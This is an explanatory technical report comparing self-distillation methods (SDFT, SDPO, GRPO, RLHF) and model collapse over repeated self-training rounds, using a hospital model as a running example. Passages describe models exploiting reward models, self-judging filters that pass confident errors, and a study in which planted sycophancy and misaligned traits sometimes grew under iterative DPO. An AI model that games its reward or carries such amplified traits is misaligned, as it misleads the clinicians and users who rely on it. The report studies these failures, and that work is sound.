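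Google's comparison used general tasks, so it is weak evidence about oncology. The main experiments on SDFT, SDPO (the method of Hübotter and colleagues) and On-Policy Self-Training compared self-distillation with SFT or GRPO, not RLHF, so they don't show how much a hospital would lose by leaving out its doctors' preferences. The hospital could test this on a small scale by training one copy of its model through the pipeline and giving a second copy the same training plus DPO on a few hundred of the doctors' comparisons. Doctors could then rate both without knowing which was which.

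### How the methods fail

The typical failure of RLHF is that the model learns to exploit the reward model. Suppose the reward model gives most answers a 1, but mistakenly gives a 10 to a long, reassuring answer that the original model would write once in a thousand attempts. If the KL penalty, which discourages departures from the original model, has weight β = 1, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability of 89 per cent. Raising β to 5 reduces the probability to 0.6 per cent, but the heavier penalty also limits real improvements.

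Self-distillation is less likely to make such a rare answer common, because the teacher would have to assign it a reasonable probability. The greater risk is reinforcing an error the model already makes often. If a model usually gives the wrong dose, that dose will tend to win a majority vote, pass the model's own review and be accepted when supplied as a hint. RLHF can correct this if the raters know the right dose, whereas self-distillation needs a document or an external check. Self-rewarding models are prone to both failures, because they search for high-scoring answers and also do the scoring.

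Training a model towards an informed teacher can also make it explore less. Kim and colleagues found that hints suppressed expressions of doubt, and *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) confirms that exploration falls without any gain in accuracy. The paper also tests pushing the student away from the teacher as a remedy. Performance briefly rose above the original model's, then collapsed as the answers grew long and no longer contained reasoning. The paper concludes that pushing the student in the same direction on every word, whether towards the teacher or away, cannot work, because good reasoning needs both reliable steps and room to explore.

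### GRPO and SDPO

GRPO with checkable rewards is reinforcement learning without human preferences. Suppose a model writes eight programs, and the two that pass their tests score 1 while the rest score 0. In the simplest version, GRPO subtracts the group's average of 0.25 from each program's score. Every word of the passing programs gets +0.75, and every word of the failing ones gets −0.25, even in lines that were correct. If all eight fail, every word gets zero and the model learns nothing from them.

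Hübotter and colleagues designed SDPO to get more information from the same attempts. The teacher's hint is an error message or a successful attempt from the same group. In one example, the student must write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher gives a lower probability mainly to the part of the code that sets the end of the range, so the correction applies where the student made the mistake.

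SDPO still needs a test or a known answer to tell which attempts succeeded. It is therefore better suited to assigning codes to medical records, where a reference code may exist, than to writing advice. In programming, accuracy after 60 training steps was 48.3 per cent when the hints included both error messages and successful attempts, compared with 42.6 per cent for successful attempts alone and 39.9 per cent for error messages alone.

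With error messages, a model can also learn before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train a separate copy of the model on each of nine very hard programming problems, stopping when that copy found a solution. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling from the unchanged model.

Like SDFT, SDPO depends on the model's ability to use a hint. It did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its advantage grew with model size in the Qwen3 family. Combining SDPO with GRPO, with 90 per cent of the weight on GRPO, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly harmed larger ones. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) instead uses GRPO for correct attempts and SDPO for incorrect ones.

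### The dispute over SDPO

#### Learning one subject

Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO usually outperformed GRPO. Across four sciences and tool use, with two models, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6 per cent, and SDPO's answers were about a third as long. GRPO did better in biology with both models.

To measure forgetting, they trained Qwen3-8B on programming and tested it on instruction following, general knowledge and the two parts of Arena-Hard.

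| Model | Programming (%) | Average of the other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO had the best balance of learning and forgetting, but mostly because it learned more. It beat GRPO by only 0.6 points on the other tests.

#### Learning four subjects in turn

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. The table shows each method's score immediately after training on a subject and again at the end of the sequence. The SDPO scores are from runs with a frozen teacher.

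| Test | Original (%) | GRPO, after that subject (%) | GRPO, at the end (%) | SDPO, after that subject (%) | SDPO, at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | 32.7 | 44.7 | 57.3 | 56.4 | 34.4 |
| Science | 50.5 | 56.4 | 61.9 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| Tool use | 48.9 | 58.7 | 57.7 | 37.4 | 9.9 |
| Programming | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Logic puzzles (not trained) | 81.6 | | 89.5 | | 72.2 |
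| General knowledge (not trained) | 86.0 | | 88.7 | | 84.2 |

GRPO ended with higher scores than the original model on all ten tests, including four not shown in the table. SDPO led early and kept its lead in science, but its average over the ten tests fell from 61.6 to 52.6 per cent.

Forgetting only partly explains the poor result in tool use. SDPO's score fell from 48.5 to 37.4 per cent during training on tool use itself. When the original model trained on tool use alone, SDPO raised the score to 55.5 per cent. The earlier stages had apparently left the model less able to learn the next subject.

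The mathematics scores are also hard to interpret, because training with SDPO on science alone raised the AIME score to 55.6 per cent, almost as high as training on mathematics did. Most of the early gain therefore probably came from something other than new mathematical skill, perhaps shorter answers that finished within the length limit. If so, the score may have fallen later partly because answers became too long again. On MATH-500, an easier test, the SDPO model still ended above the original model, at 77.4 per cent against 73.9.

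Even training on one subject lowered some scores, mainly on tests that were related but not very similar to it. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by 1.3 to 4.2 points after SDPO on any one of the four subjects. A hospital that trains its model to extract side effects should therefore also test it on related tasks, such as checking drug interactions.

#### Why SDPO may change a model more

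Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that training a student on its own text does not by itself keep it close to the original model. For any given success rate, the smallest change, measured by KL divergence, comes from the reweighting described at the start of this section, which raises the probability of every successful answer by the same factor. A teacher with a hint may favour some successful answers over others, which moves the student further from the original model.

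In the ramipril example, the demonstration raised the combined probability of the two acceptable answers from 50 to 90 per cent. Proportional reweighting would have given them 54 and 36 per cent, a KL divergence of 0.37 from the original model. The teacher gave them 30 and 60 per cent, a divergence of 0.50. The extra change is worthwhile if repeating the test is better advice, but not if the teacher merely copied the style of the demonstration.

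The proof shows that SDPO's target cannot be closer to the original model than this reweighting is. Wang, Zhao and colleagues assume from earlier experiments that a larger change always causes more forgetting, which the proof does not show. Their measurements fit the argument, since SDPO changed the model's weights and answers more than GRPO did.

#### Teacher updates

Hübotter and colleagues found that using the current student as the teacher eventually made training diverge. The best programming score in those runs was 36.1 per cent, compared with 48.8 for a frozen teacher and 49.3 for a moving-average teacher whose weights moved 1 per cent of the way towards the student's at each step. A teacher that blended the original teacher's predictions with the current teacher's reached 50.6.

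Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried several rates on mathematics. The AIME score stayed between 56 and 58 per cent at rates up to 1 per cent, but fell to 52.7 at 2 per cent and 34.4 at 5 per cent. No rate was best for every subject.

They then updated the teacher only every ten steps, moving it 40 per cent of the way to the student each time, about as far as ten updates of 5 per cent would. The AIME score rose from 34.4 to 55.0 per cent. Replacing the teacher completely every ten steps gave 57.5 per cent, slightly better than never updating it. Updating the teacher towards the student can therefore help, provided it doesn't happen at every step.

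When the model was trained on several subjects in sequence at the 5 per cent rate, it scored zero or nearly zero on every test by the end of the tool-use stage and endlessly repeated "boxed", a formatting command. The mathematics and science prompts had included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, but the tool-use prompts had not. The likely cause is a loop in which the student produced the word, the teacher gave it a high probability, and training made both more likely to use it. Training on programming instead of tool use in the third stage prevented the total collapse, though the tool-use score still fell to 0.7 per cent.

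#### Why the two studies disagree

Wang, Zhao and colleagues obtained their main result with a frozen teacher, so fast teacher updates cannot explain it. The studies differ in several other ways.

| | Hübotter and colleagues, forgetting test | Wang, Zhao and colleagues, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Programming | Four subjects in turn |
| Model | Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
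| Teacher's hint | Successful attempts and error messages | Successful attempts |
| Teacher updates | 1% per step | None |
| SDPO learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

The number of subjects matters, since most of SDPO's losses appeared in the third and fourth stages. But it cannot fully explain them, because Shenfeld and colleagues used SDFT to train a model on three skills in turn, and the model retained the earlier skills.

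Thinking mode is an unlikely cause, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that SDPO did even more damage to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which does not use it. The model's average over eight tests fell from 51.6 per cent to 34.9 after training on mathematics and to 11.6 after training on three subjects, while GRPO raised it to 71.8. The severity of the problem depends on the model, since the average for a thinking version of Olmo hardly changed under SDPO (46.0 to 45.6 per cent), although GRPO raised it to 59.9.

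The learning rate is the most plausible remaining explanation. Wang, Zhao and colleagues say they took their learning rates from Hübotter and colleagues, who used 0.00001 for SDPO in science and tool use. But Hübotter and colleagues measured forgetting only after the programming run, which used a rate ten times lower, so their reassuring result may not apply to the higher rate.

The higher rate also makes the comparison with GRPO uneven. In the four-subject experiment, GRPO used a rate of 0.000001 and trained on eight questions per step, while SDPO trained on 32. Over 50 steps, SDPO made larger updates and covered 1,600 questions, compared with 400 for GRPO. These settings may account for some of GRPO's good retention. But GRPO still finished ahead in three of the four subjects, so its retention was not just a failure to learn.

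Neither paper tests whether the learning rate is the cause. A hospital that wants to use SDPO for several tasks should start with the lower rate and retest every earlier task after each stage. If its tasks have checkable answers and it cares more about keeping old skills than about learning quickly, GRPO is the safer choice on present evidence.

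## What happens to quality over repeated rounds

Once the hospital has trained its model on one batch of generated answers, the trained model can generate the next batch. If its answers are better, the new training data should be better too, so gains could accumulate over repeated rounds, but errors can also accumulate. In published experiments, one code model lost almost nine-tenths of its score on a programming test within five rounds, while a small chat model kept most of its gain through 20 rounds.

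### Two simple models of repetition

#### Errors

Suppose that training reproduces the accepted answers exactly, so that the updated model is right as often as its training data were. If a filter passes right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b:

odds after k rounds = starting odds × (a/b)ᵏ.

The table starts from a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1.

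| Pass rate for right answers | Pass rate for wrong answers | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 93% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 90% | 54% | 48% | 41% |

If a model filters its own answers by rating them, it can favour wrong ones on questions where its errors sound more certain than its correct answers.

The top row is too optimistic because the pass rates will not stay the same. Suppose that 100 of the 400 wrong answers in every thousand are confident errors, which pass 90 per cent of the time, just as right answers do. The other 300 are easy errors, which pass 10 per cent of the time. The filter still passes 30 per cent of wrong answers in the first round, but it removes most of the easy errors and leaves most of the confident ones.

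| Round | Right before filtering | Pass rate for wrong answers | Share of all answers accepted | Right among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 66% | 82% |
| 2 | 82% | 70% | 86% | 85% |
| 3 | 85% | 87% | 90% | 86% |

Accuracy stalls at about 86 per cent, although nobody has changed the filter. Nearly all the errors that remain are ones it cannot catch.

#### Lost variety

A model can also lose variety without making more errors. A simple example is a bell curve refitted each round to 100 samples from the previous round's curve. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 1 per cent too low on average, because the samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. After 100 rounds, the curve keeps on average 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its original variance. A typical run keeps only about 13 per cent, since a few runs with unusually high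 variance pull up the average. With 10,000 samples per round, the average would be 99 per cent.

Over repeated rounds, a language model loses rare answers first. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 samples, and a model that reproduces those samples exactly can never write it again. The answer's expected share stays at 1 per cent because it appears two or three times in other runs, but the runs that lose it do not recover. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) derives a similar result for repeated self-distillation. The expected change in the model's parameters is zero, yet sampling noise can reduce its expected entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are.

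*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier theory to describe this process as a random walk. Each round moves the model a random distance, roughly proportional to 1/√n for n samples, and nothing brings it back. Using more samples each round would shorten the steps, but the sample size would have to grow faster than the number of rounds, which soon becomes impractical. Han and colleagues instead train a filter on labelled examples to pull the model back towards the truth. Their theory covers simple statistical distributions, which are very different from a hospital's language model.

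The settings used to generate text can speed up the loss. If a model prefers one option to another by 4 to 1, the pipeline samples at a temperature of 0.8, and each new model exactly copies the sampled distribution, the preference grows to 69 to 1 after five rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) therefore advises against very low temperatures and strict truncation in repeated training. Simple Self-Distillation uses truncation, so repeating it calls for caution. If truncation removes a workable but unlikely option in one round, the next round has little chance of restoring it.

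### Model collapse and verified data

In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) experimented with models ranging from simple statistical models to a language model. They found that rare events disappeared first, and that the models' output later narrowed until it bore little resemblance to the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that this depends on discarding the original data. If each round's output is added to the real data instead of replacing it, the error stays within a fixed limit.

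Keeping the real data helps because a rare side effect described in an original letter stays in the training set even if the model stops writing about it. This protection weakens as generated text is added. If each round adds as much generated text as there was original data, the original data make up only a tenth of the total after nine rounds. "Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures" recommends including human data in every round and capping the share of generated data, but the safe share depends on the task. Our hospital has few expert answers to include, but it has real letters and guidelines.

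A filter can also bring in outside information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically for linear regression, where a model estimates a set of numbers from noisy data. A verifier has its own estimate of those numbers and accepts a generated data point only if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. In the first round, filtering reduces the random error in the model's estimates but introduces any bias in the verifier's estimate, so the model improves only if the reduction in error outweighs the added bias. Over many rounds, the model converges on the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

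Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg, the model starts at 8 mg, and the verifier's estimate centres on 11 mg. If each round halves the gap between the model's dose and the verifier's, the model's dose changes as follows.

| Round | Model's dose (mg) | Error (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
| Limit | 11 | 1 |

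The model is best after two rounds. Each later round makes it worse while bringing it closer to what the verifier accepts. A stricter verifier would speed this up without changing the end point. The proof of exact convergence also requires the number of accepted samples to keep growing.

Yi and colleagues saw early gains followed by a plateau in two practical tests. One used a small image generator first trained on just 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. Over 40 rounds, it trained on the tenth of its pictures that a separate network, the verifier, rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. With weaker verifiers, quality plateaued earlier or declined.

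In the other test, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries for 15 rounds and trained on the 12.5 per cent that most resembled human-written summaries. Its score rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, the score fluctuated around its starting point, so unfiltered training did not cause a collapse here either. The filter used a human-written summary for every article, which is far more information than our hospital's filter would have.

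The theory assumes a fixed verifier. When a model judges its own answers, its judgments change as it is trained, so there may be no outside signal to steer it in any particular direction.

### Five rounds with four code models

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared unfiltered training, external checks and self-judging over repeated rounds, using four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the model trained on them for 3,000 steps. The next round continued from the updated weights.

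Two external checks filtered the programs. One kept those that Python could compile, and the other rejected those that were very short or repetitive. Two more filters used self-judging. One kept the quarter of the programs to which the model gave the highest probability. The other compared the probabilities the model gave to "good" and "bad" as descriptions of each program, and kept the best-rated quarter.

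The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the start and after five rounds. MBPP+ is a set of basic Python problems.

| Model and test | Start | No filter | Compiles | Not short or repetitive | Most probable | Rated "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
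| Code Llama-7B, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

Every model ended far below its starting score, whichever filter was used. Scores fell most on harder problems. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 23.8 per cent of the LiveCodeBench contest problems at the start, 3.3 per cent after one unfiltered round and none after five.

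#### Which filter worked best?

In Song, Cai and Zhao's experiments, external checks did not keep any model stable. Self-review with a "good" or "bad" rating finished best on HumanEval+ for three of the four models. It finished best on MBPP+ for none of them, but two models did best there with no filter. Given these results, the paper's conclusion that stable repeated training requires external verification instead of self-review is hard to accept as stated.

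Many of these differences are also too small to rank the filters. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, and Qwen2.5-Coder solves four more of them with self-judging than with the compile check. Every score corresponds to a whole number of problems, as if each model had answered each problem once, although the paper describes 200 attempts per problem.

Another experiment suggests that chance had a large effect. Song, Cai and Zhao reversed some of the compile filter's decisions at random and measured how much of its original score Qwen2.5-Coder kept on HumanEval, an easier version of HumanEval+. The model kept 23 per cent with no decisions reversed, 4 per cent with one in 20 reversed, and 26 per cent with one in five reversed. More errors should not improve a filter, so its true effect is probably smaller than the variation between runs.

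#### What the compile check missed

A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, or fail as soon as it runs. The paper reports that 88.2 per cent of a sample of 500 programs passed an execution check after one round with the compile filter. But the check counted programs as passing if they failed only because they could not import a library, and these made up 76.2 per cent of the sample. Only 12.0 per cent ran without an error, and those programs did not necessarily solve the intended problem.

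The experiment therefore shows that a weak external check is not enough, but it does not test a strong one. Zhou and colleagues used a stricter launch check for game projects, and their model kept improving over three rounds.

Song, Cai and Zhao also tried replacing 5 per cent of the training programs with fresh, verified ones. After five rounds, the model kept 18 per cent of its original score, compared with 25 per cent without the fresh programs. Adding 250 fresh programs per round was clearly not enough to prevent the decline, but given the variation between runs, this does not show that real data are harmful.

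#### When a filter stops filtering

The paper also contains a proof that a filter which treats all of a model's answers alike has no effect. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c, and r(c) the probability that the filter accepts it. Among accepted programs, the probability of c is

q(c) = p(c) × r(c) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p × r over all programs. If r has the same value κ for every program the model is likely to write, then Z is also κ, and q(c) = p(c) × κ / κ = p(c). For example, suppose a model writes three programs with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the filter accepts a quarter of each. The accepted shares are 12.5, 7.5 and 5 per cent of the total, which still have the ratio 50 to 30 to 20. The filter has discarded three-quarters of the data without changing what the model learns.

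The proof is correct, but it assumes equal acceptance and does not show that self-judging must lead to it. The same conclusion applies to an external check once nearly every output passes, as when the check is whether code compiles and the model has learned to write code that compiles but is often wrong.

Some evidence suggests that self-judging had little effect by the end. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 32.0 per cent of the programs accepted by self-judging passed the lenient execution check, compared with 33.4 per cent in the unfiltered run. By then the filter was apparently not selecting for programs that run, and it may never have done so.

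#### Damage in the first round

Much of the decline happened before any round was repeated. The table shows how many of the 164 HumanEval+ problems the models solved without a filter.

| Model | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 28 | 15 | 12 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 45 | 27 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 61 | 43 | 7 |
| Code Llama-7B | 47 | 30 | 22 |

The training data for the first round came from the original models, so errors had not yet passed from one generation to the next. For three of the models, more than half of the total decline came in that round. With the compile filter, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 61 problems to 20 in the first round and then only to 16.

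This suggests that the training itself was too aggressive. The average loss was mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, so the models typically gave the next token in a program a probability of roughly 94 to 98 per cent. They may have nearly memorised the 5,000 programs. Training the same models for equally long on human-written code would show how much damage the procedure does by itself, but Song, Cai and Zhao do not report such a test.

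### Rounds without a collapse

*SPECTRUM* (2026) reports a different outcome in the same field, also over five rounds. When a model trained on all of its own programs, without a filter, its accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the variety of its correct programs fell to 66.4 per cent of the starting level. A model trained with a modified method kept 89.9 per cent of the variety and solved 2.2 percentage points more problems within 64 attempts. Repeated training without a filter therefore does not always lower accuracy, but measuring accuracy alone can miss a loss of variety.

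*On-Policy Self-Training* followed a small Gemma 4 model for longer. The table gives its scores when it answered without reasoning first.

| Rounds | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 43.1 |
| 7 | 47.7 |
| 12 | 46.2 |
| 20 | 46.2 |

More than half of the gain came in the first three rounds. The later decline is small and may be partly due to chance, since the seven-round score had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between training runs. The safest conclusion is that the model stopped improving after about seven rounds but did not collapse.

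Writing more questions in each round did not help much either. The score was 43.8 per cent with 57 questions per round, 47.2 with 171, 47.7 with 285 and 46.9 with 570. The limit was probably what the model could teach itself rather than how much text it produced.

Quality often peaks early when distillation is repeated. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) reports 58.6, 61.2, 62.1 and 61.0 per cent accuracy on mathematics problems over four rounds. Each round takes about as much compute as the last, so the paper recommends stopping after one or two.

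Earlier methods also used few rounds. In ReST-EM, from 2023, a model answered questions, trained on the answers that passed an external check, and repeated the process. In 2024, researchers coined the term "self-improvement reversal" for cases where test accuracy rose over several rounds while the variety of solutions and performance on unfamiliar problems fell. The results in "SPECTRUM" fit the first part of this pattern, the rise in test accuracy.

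Performance can fall over repeated rounds even when the teacher has privileged context. In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks in simulated environments, using the student from each cycle as the teacher for the next. With existing methods, performance fell over successive cycles. The models also got worse at the tasks when given the privileged context, so each new teacher gave poorer guidance. The paper's remedy preserved the model's ability to use this context and concentrated training on the steps where the context made the most difference. Over three cycles, this raised success in the final cycle by an average of 22.5 points.

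The hospital would therefore need to check the teacher as well as the student, because a model could answer more questions without a guideline in its prompt but become worse at following a guideline when it has one.

### Restarting from the original model

In each round, a pipeline can either train the latest model further or train the original model on the latest data. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches over 50 rounds, using OPT-125M, a very small language model, and 1,000 short passages of software documentation. In every round, the latest model wrote one continuation for each passage, and the next model trained only on these continuations.

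To measure variety, Gu and colleagues had each model respond to a fixed set of prompts, then used a separate model to turn each response into a list of 384 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. They treated each list as a point and calculated a logarithmic measure of the volume the points occupy. This volume is small when all the responses have nearly the same meaning, because their points lie close together.

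| Method | Change in the logarithm after 50 rounds | Average spread kept in each of the 384 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the original model | −151 | About 67% |
| Continue from the latest model | −1,537 | About 2% |

The last column is a geometric average, calculated by dividing the change by 384 and reversing the logarithm. Restarting preserved far more variety. Most of its loss came early, since the change had already reached −139 after five rounds and then fluctuated with little further decline.

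Restarting from the original weights each round works because damage to the weights cannot accumulate, though faults can still pass from one round to the next through the generated text. Restarting also erases what the model learned in earlier rounds unless the newest data cover it again, so the hospital may need to keep the accepted answers from every round.

The experiment measured the variety of the responses but not whether they were correct. It trained without a filter or any real text, so its conditions were harsher than those of most practical pipelines. On-Policy Self-Training started each round from the previous round's weights and ran for 20 rounds without a collapse, so continuing from the latest model is not enough to cause one.

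### What could explain the different results

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause stands out.

| | Song, Cai and Zhao | On-Policy Self-Training | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Four code models, 1.1 to 7 billion parameters | Gemma 4 E2B, a chat model | OPT-125M |
| Rounds | 5 | Up to 20 | 50 |
| New material per round | 5,000 programs | 285 questions before filtering | 1,000 short passages |
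| Prompts | The same set every round | New questions every round | The same set every round |
| What the student learns from | The text itself | Teacher's word probabilities | The text itself |
| Filter | None, weak external checks or self-judging | Agreement between the model's answers, and removal of easy questions | None |
| Weights | Carried forward | Carried forward, with an averaged teacher | Carried forward or reset |
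| Result | Accuracy fell sharply | Accuracy rose, then levelled off | Variety fell, much less with resets |

Researchers have tested some of these differences directly. Gu and colleagues found that resetting the weights preserved variety, but they did not measure accuracy. Yi and colleagues found that strong outside verification improved summaries, while unfiltered training brought no lasting gain. The Gemma model in On-Policy Self-Training improved even without filters, so filtering cannot be the main reason it did not collapse.

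Learning from a teacher's probabilities instead of text is another plausible reason the model did not collapse. However, ordinary SFT on the same generated questions also left the Gemma model slightly above its starting score, so copying generated text does not always cause a collapse, at least with this amount of data. An averaged teacher is not essential for avoiding a collapse either, because the model did not fall below its starting score when the current student was the teacher.

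The amount of training is the most likely explanation for the severe losses in the code models, given how much they lost in the first round. The earlier comparison of unfiltered programming data also suggests this, because the model that trained for much longer got worse while the other improved. But nobody has yet repeated the experiment by Song, Cai and Zhao with fewer training steps, a lower learning rate or a filter that runs proper tests. Nobody has tested writing new questions in each round either, though this should reduce memorisation.

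The choice of test exaggerates the contrast. A working program requires hundreds of correct tokens in a row, so small errors in word choice can break it. The MMLU scores come from comparing the probabilities of a few fixed options, so small errors are much less likely to change the result. A model that writes advice for a hospital will probably be more fragile than the MMLU results suggest.

### What to measure in each round

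#### Scores on an outside test

The most important measure is accuracy on questions whose answers do not come from the pipeline. The hospital should test the model after the first round, before paying for a second, because the code models had lost much of their ability after one round. The test should cover general skills and unusual cases as well as the target task. Training on several fields in sequence requires even wider testing, because training on a later field can make the model worse at an earlier one.

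Small changes are hard to detect. If a model answers 60 per cent of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a gain of two points could easily be chance. Testing several answers to each question helps, but it does not make up for having too few questions. The hospital should keep a second set of questions for the end, because if it uses one test to pick the best of ten rounds, that round's score on the test will tend to be too high.

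#### Variety

Accuracy and variety of outputs can change independently. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains models to absorb new text into their weights. In one of its experiments, accuracy rose from 35.4 to 36.5 per cent between the second and fourth rounds, while the number of distinct outputs per 100 fell from 82 to 5. In another, accuracy fell from 35.1 to 6.7 per cent in a single round, but 99 of every 100 outputs were still distinct.

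After each round, the hospital can run the same prompts at the same temperature and count how many different answers the model gives. For longer text, a simple measure is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs. Gu and colleagues found that their volume measure fell before repeated phrases became common, so it may give earlier warning. The volume measure requires only the model's outputs.

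Low variety is a problem when a model always suggests the same diagnosis for an ambiguous set of symptoms, but not when it gives the same correct dose 100 times. The most informative measures are therefore the number of distinct correct answers on questions that have more than one, and the share of hard questions that the model answers correctly at least once in several attempts.

#### Acceptance and true accuracy

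A rising acceptance rate can mean that the answers are improving or that the filter has stopped catching errors. To tell the difference, clinicians can mark a random sample of accepted and rejected answers without knowing which are which.

Suppose the filter accepts 860 of 1,000 answers, and clinicians find that 85 per cent of a sample of the accepted answers and 60 per cent of a sample of the rejected ones are right. The filter has then accepted about 731 right answers and rejected about 84, so it passes about 90 per cent of right answers. It also passes about 129 of the 185 wrong ones, or 70 per cent. The ratio of the two rates is 1.3, compared with 3 in the first round of the earlier example. Filtering stops improving the data as the ratio approaches 1, and makes the data worse if the ratio falls below 1.

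Some filters keep a fixed share of the answers, such as the best-rated quarter. The acceptance rate then cannot change, so the hospital has to compare the model's average rating with the clinicians' marks. If the rating rises while the marks stay level or fall, the model may be giving high ratings to its own mistakes.

#### When to stop

In *LoOPSD* (2026), the teacher is the same model as the student, with some of its layers repeated. Training stops when a validation test can no longer find a useful version of the teacher, or after a preset number of rounds. The hospital could adapt this rule by checking whether a document or worked answer still makes the teacher better than the student. *On-Policy Self-Training* leaves stopping without labelled data to future work, so the hospital still needs a small set of marked answers.

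A sensible first plan would be to run two or three rounds and save a copy of the model after each. If the outside score has not improved by more than chance, or if variety has dropped sharply, the hospital can return to the last good copy. Before trying again, it should change the filter, add new documents or train for fewer steps, because another round of the same procedure is likely to repeat the same errors.

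## Effects on bias, unwanted traits and safety training

A filter that checks only whether answers are correct will accept two answers that give the same correct dose, even if one also flatters the doctor and sounds far more certain than the evidence allows. It also doesn't check how the model handles requests outside the field, such as a harmful request it used to refuse. Training can therefore change these behaviours while the model's medical scores rise.

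### Traits over repeated rounds

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait grows when models repeatedly train on model-written text. The seven traits, planted one at a time, were mystical "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment. The misaligned model gave harmful advice, such as telling someone to put a whole bonus into one start-up.

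Each experiment began with a model fine-tuned on a small set of examples of one trait. This seed model answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on its answers. That copy then wrote the data for the next cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as growing if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth cycle or later.

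#### Copying answers and documents

With SFT, traits mostly held steady or faded, and the exceptions depended on small details of the setup. The "lucky" trait grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later cycle used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Using 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle kept "bliss" roughly level.

Whether a trait grew depended largely on chance. Roe and colleagues took one run in which a trait had grown and repeated it ten times from the same seed model, changing only the random seeds. The trait did not grow in any of the repeats. Sycophancy grew in five of ten repeats, but in none when they also retrained the seed model.

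In a follow-up test of three of the traits, models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, and the traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Trait growth also tended to ruin the text in both settings, and the luckiest SFT model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

#### Preference training

DPO trains a model to make a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. In these experiments, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always preferred the newest version. Traits grew across a wide range of settings when the weights carried over from cycle to cycle, but mostly did not when each cycle restarted from the original model. With carried-over weights, the text stayed fairly coherent, although the sentences became much shorter.

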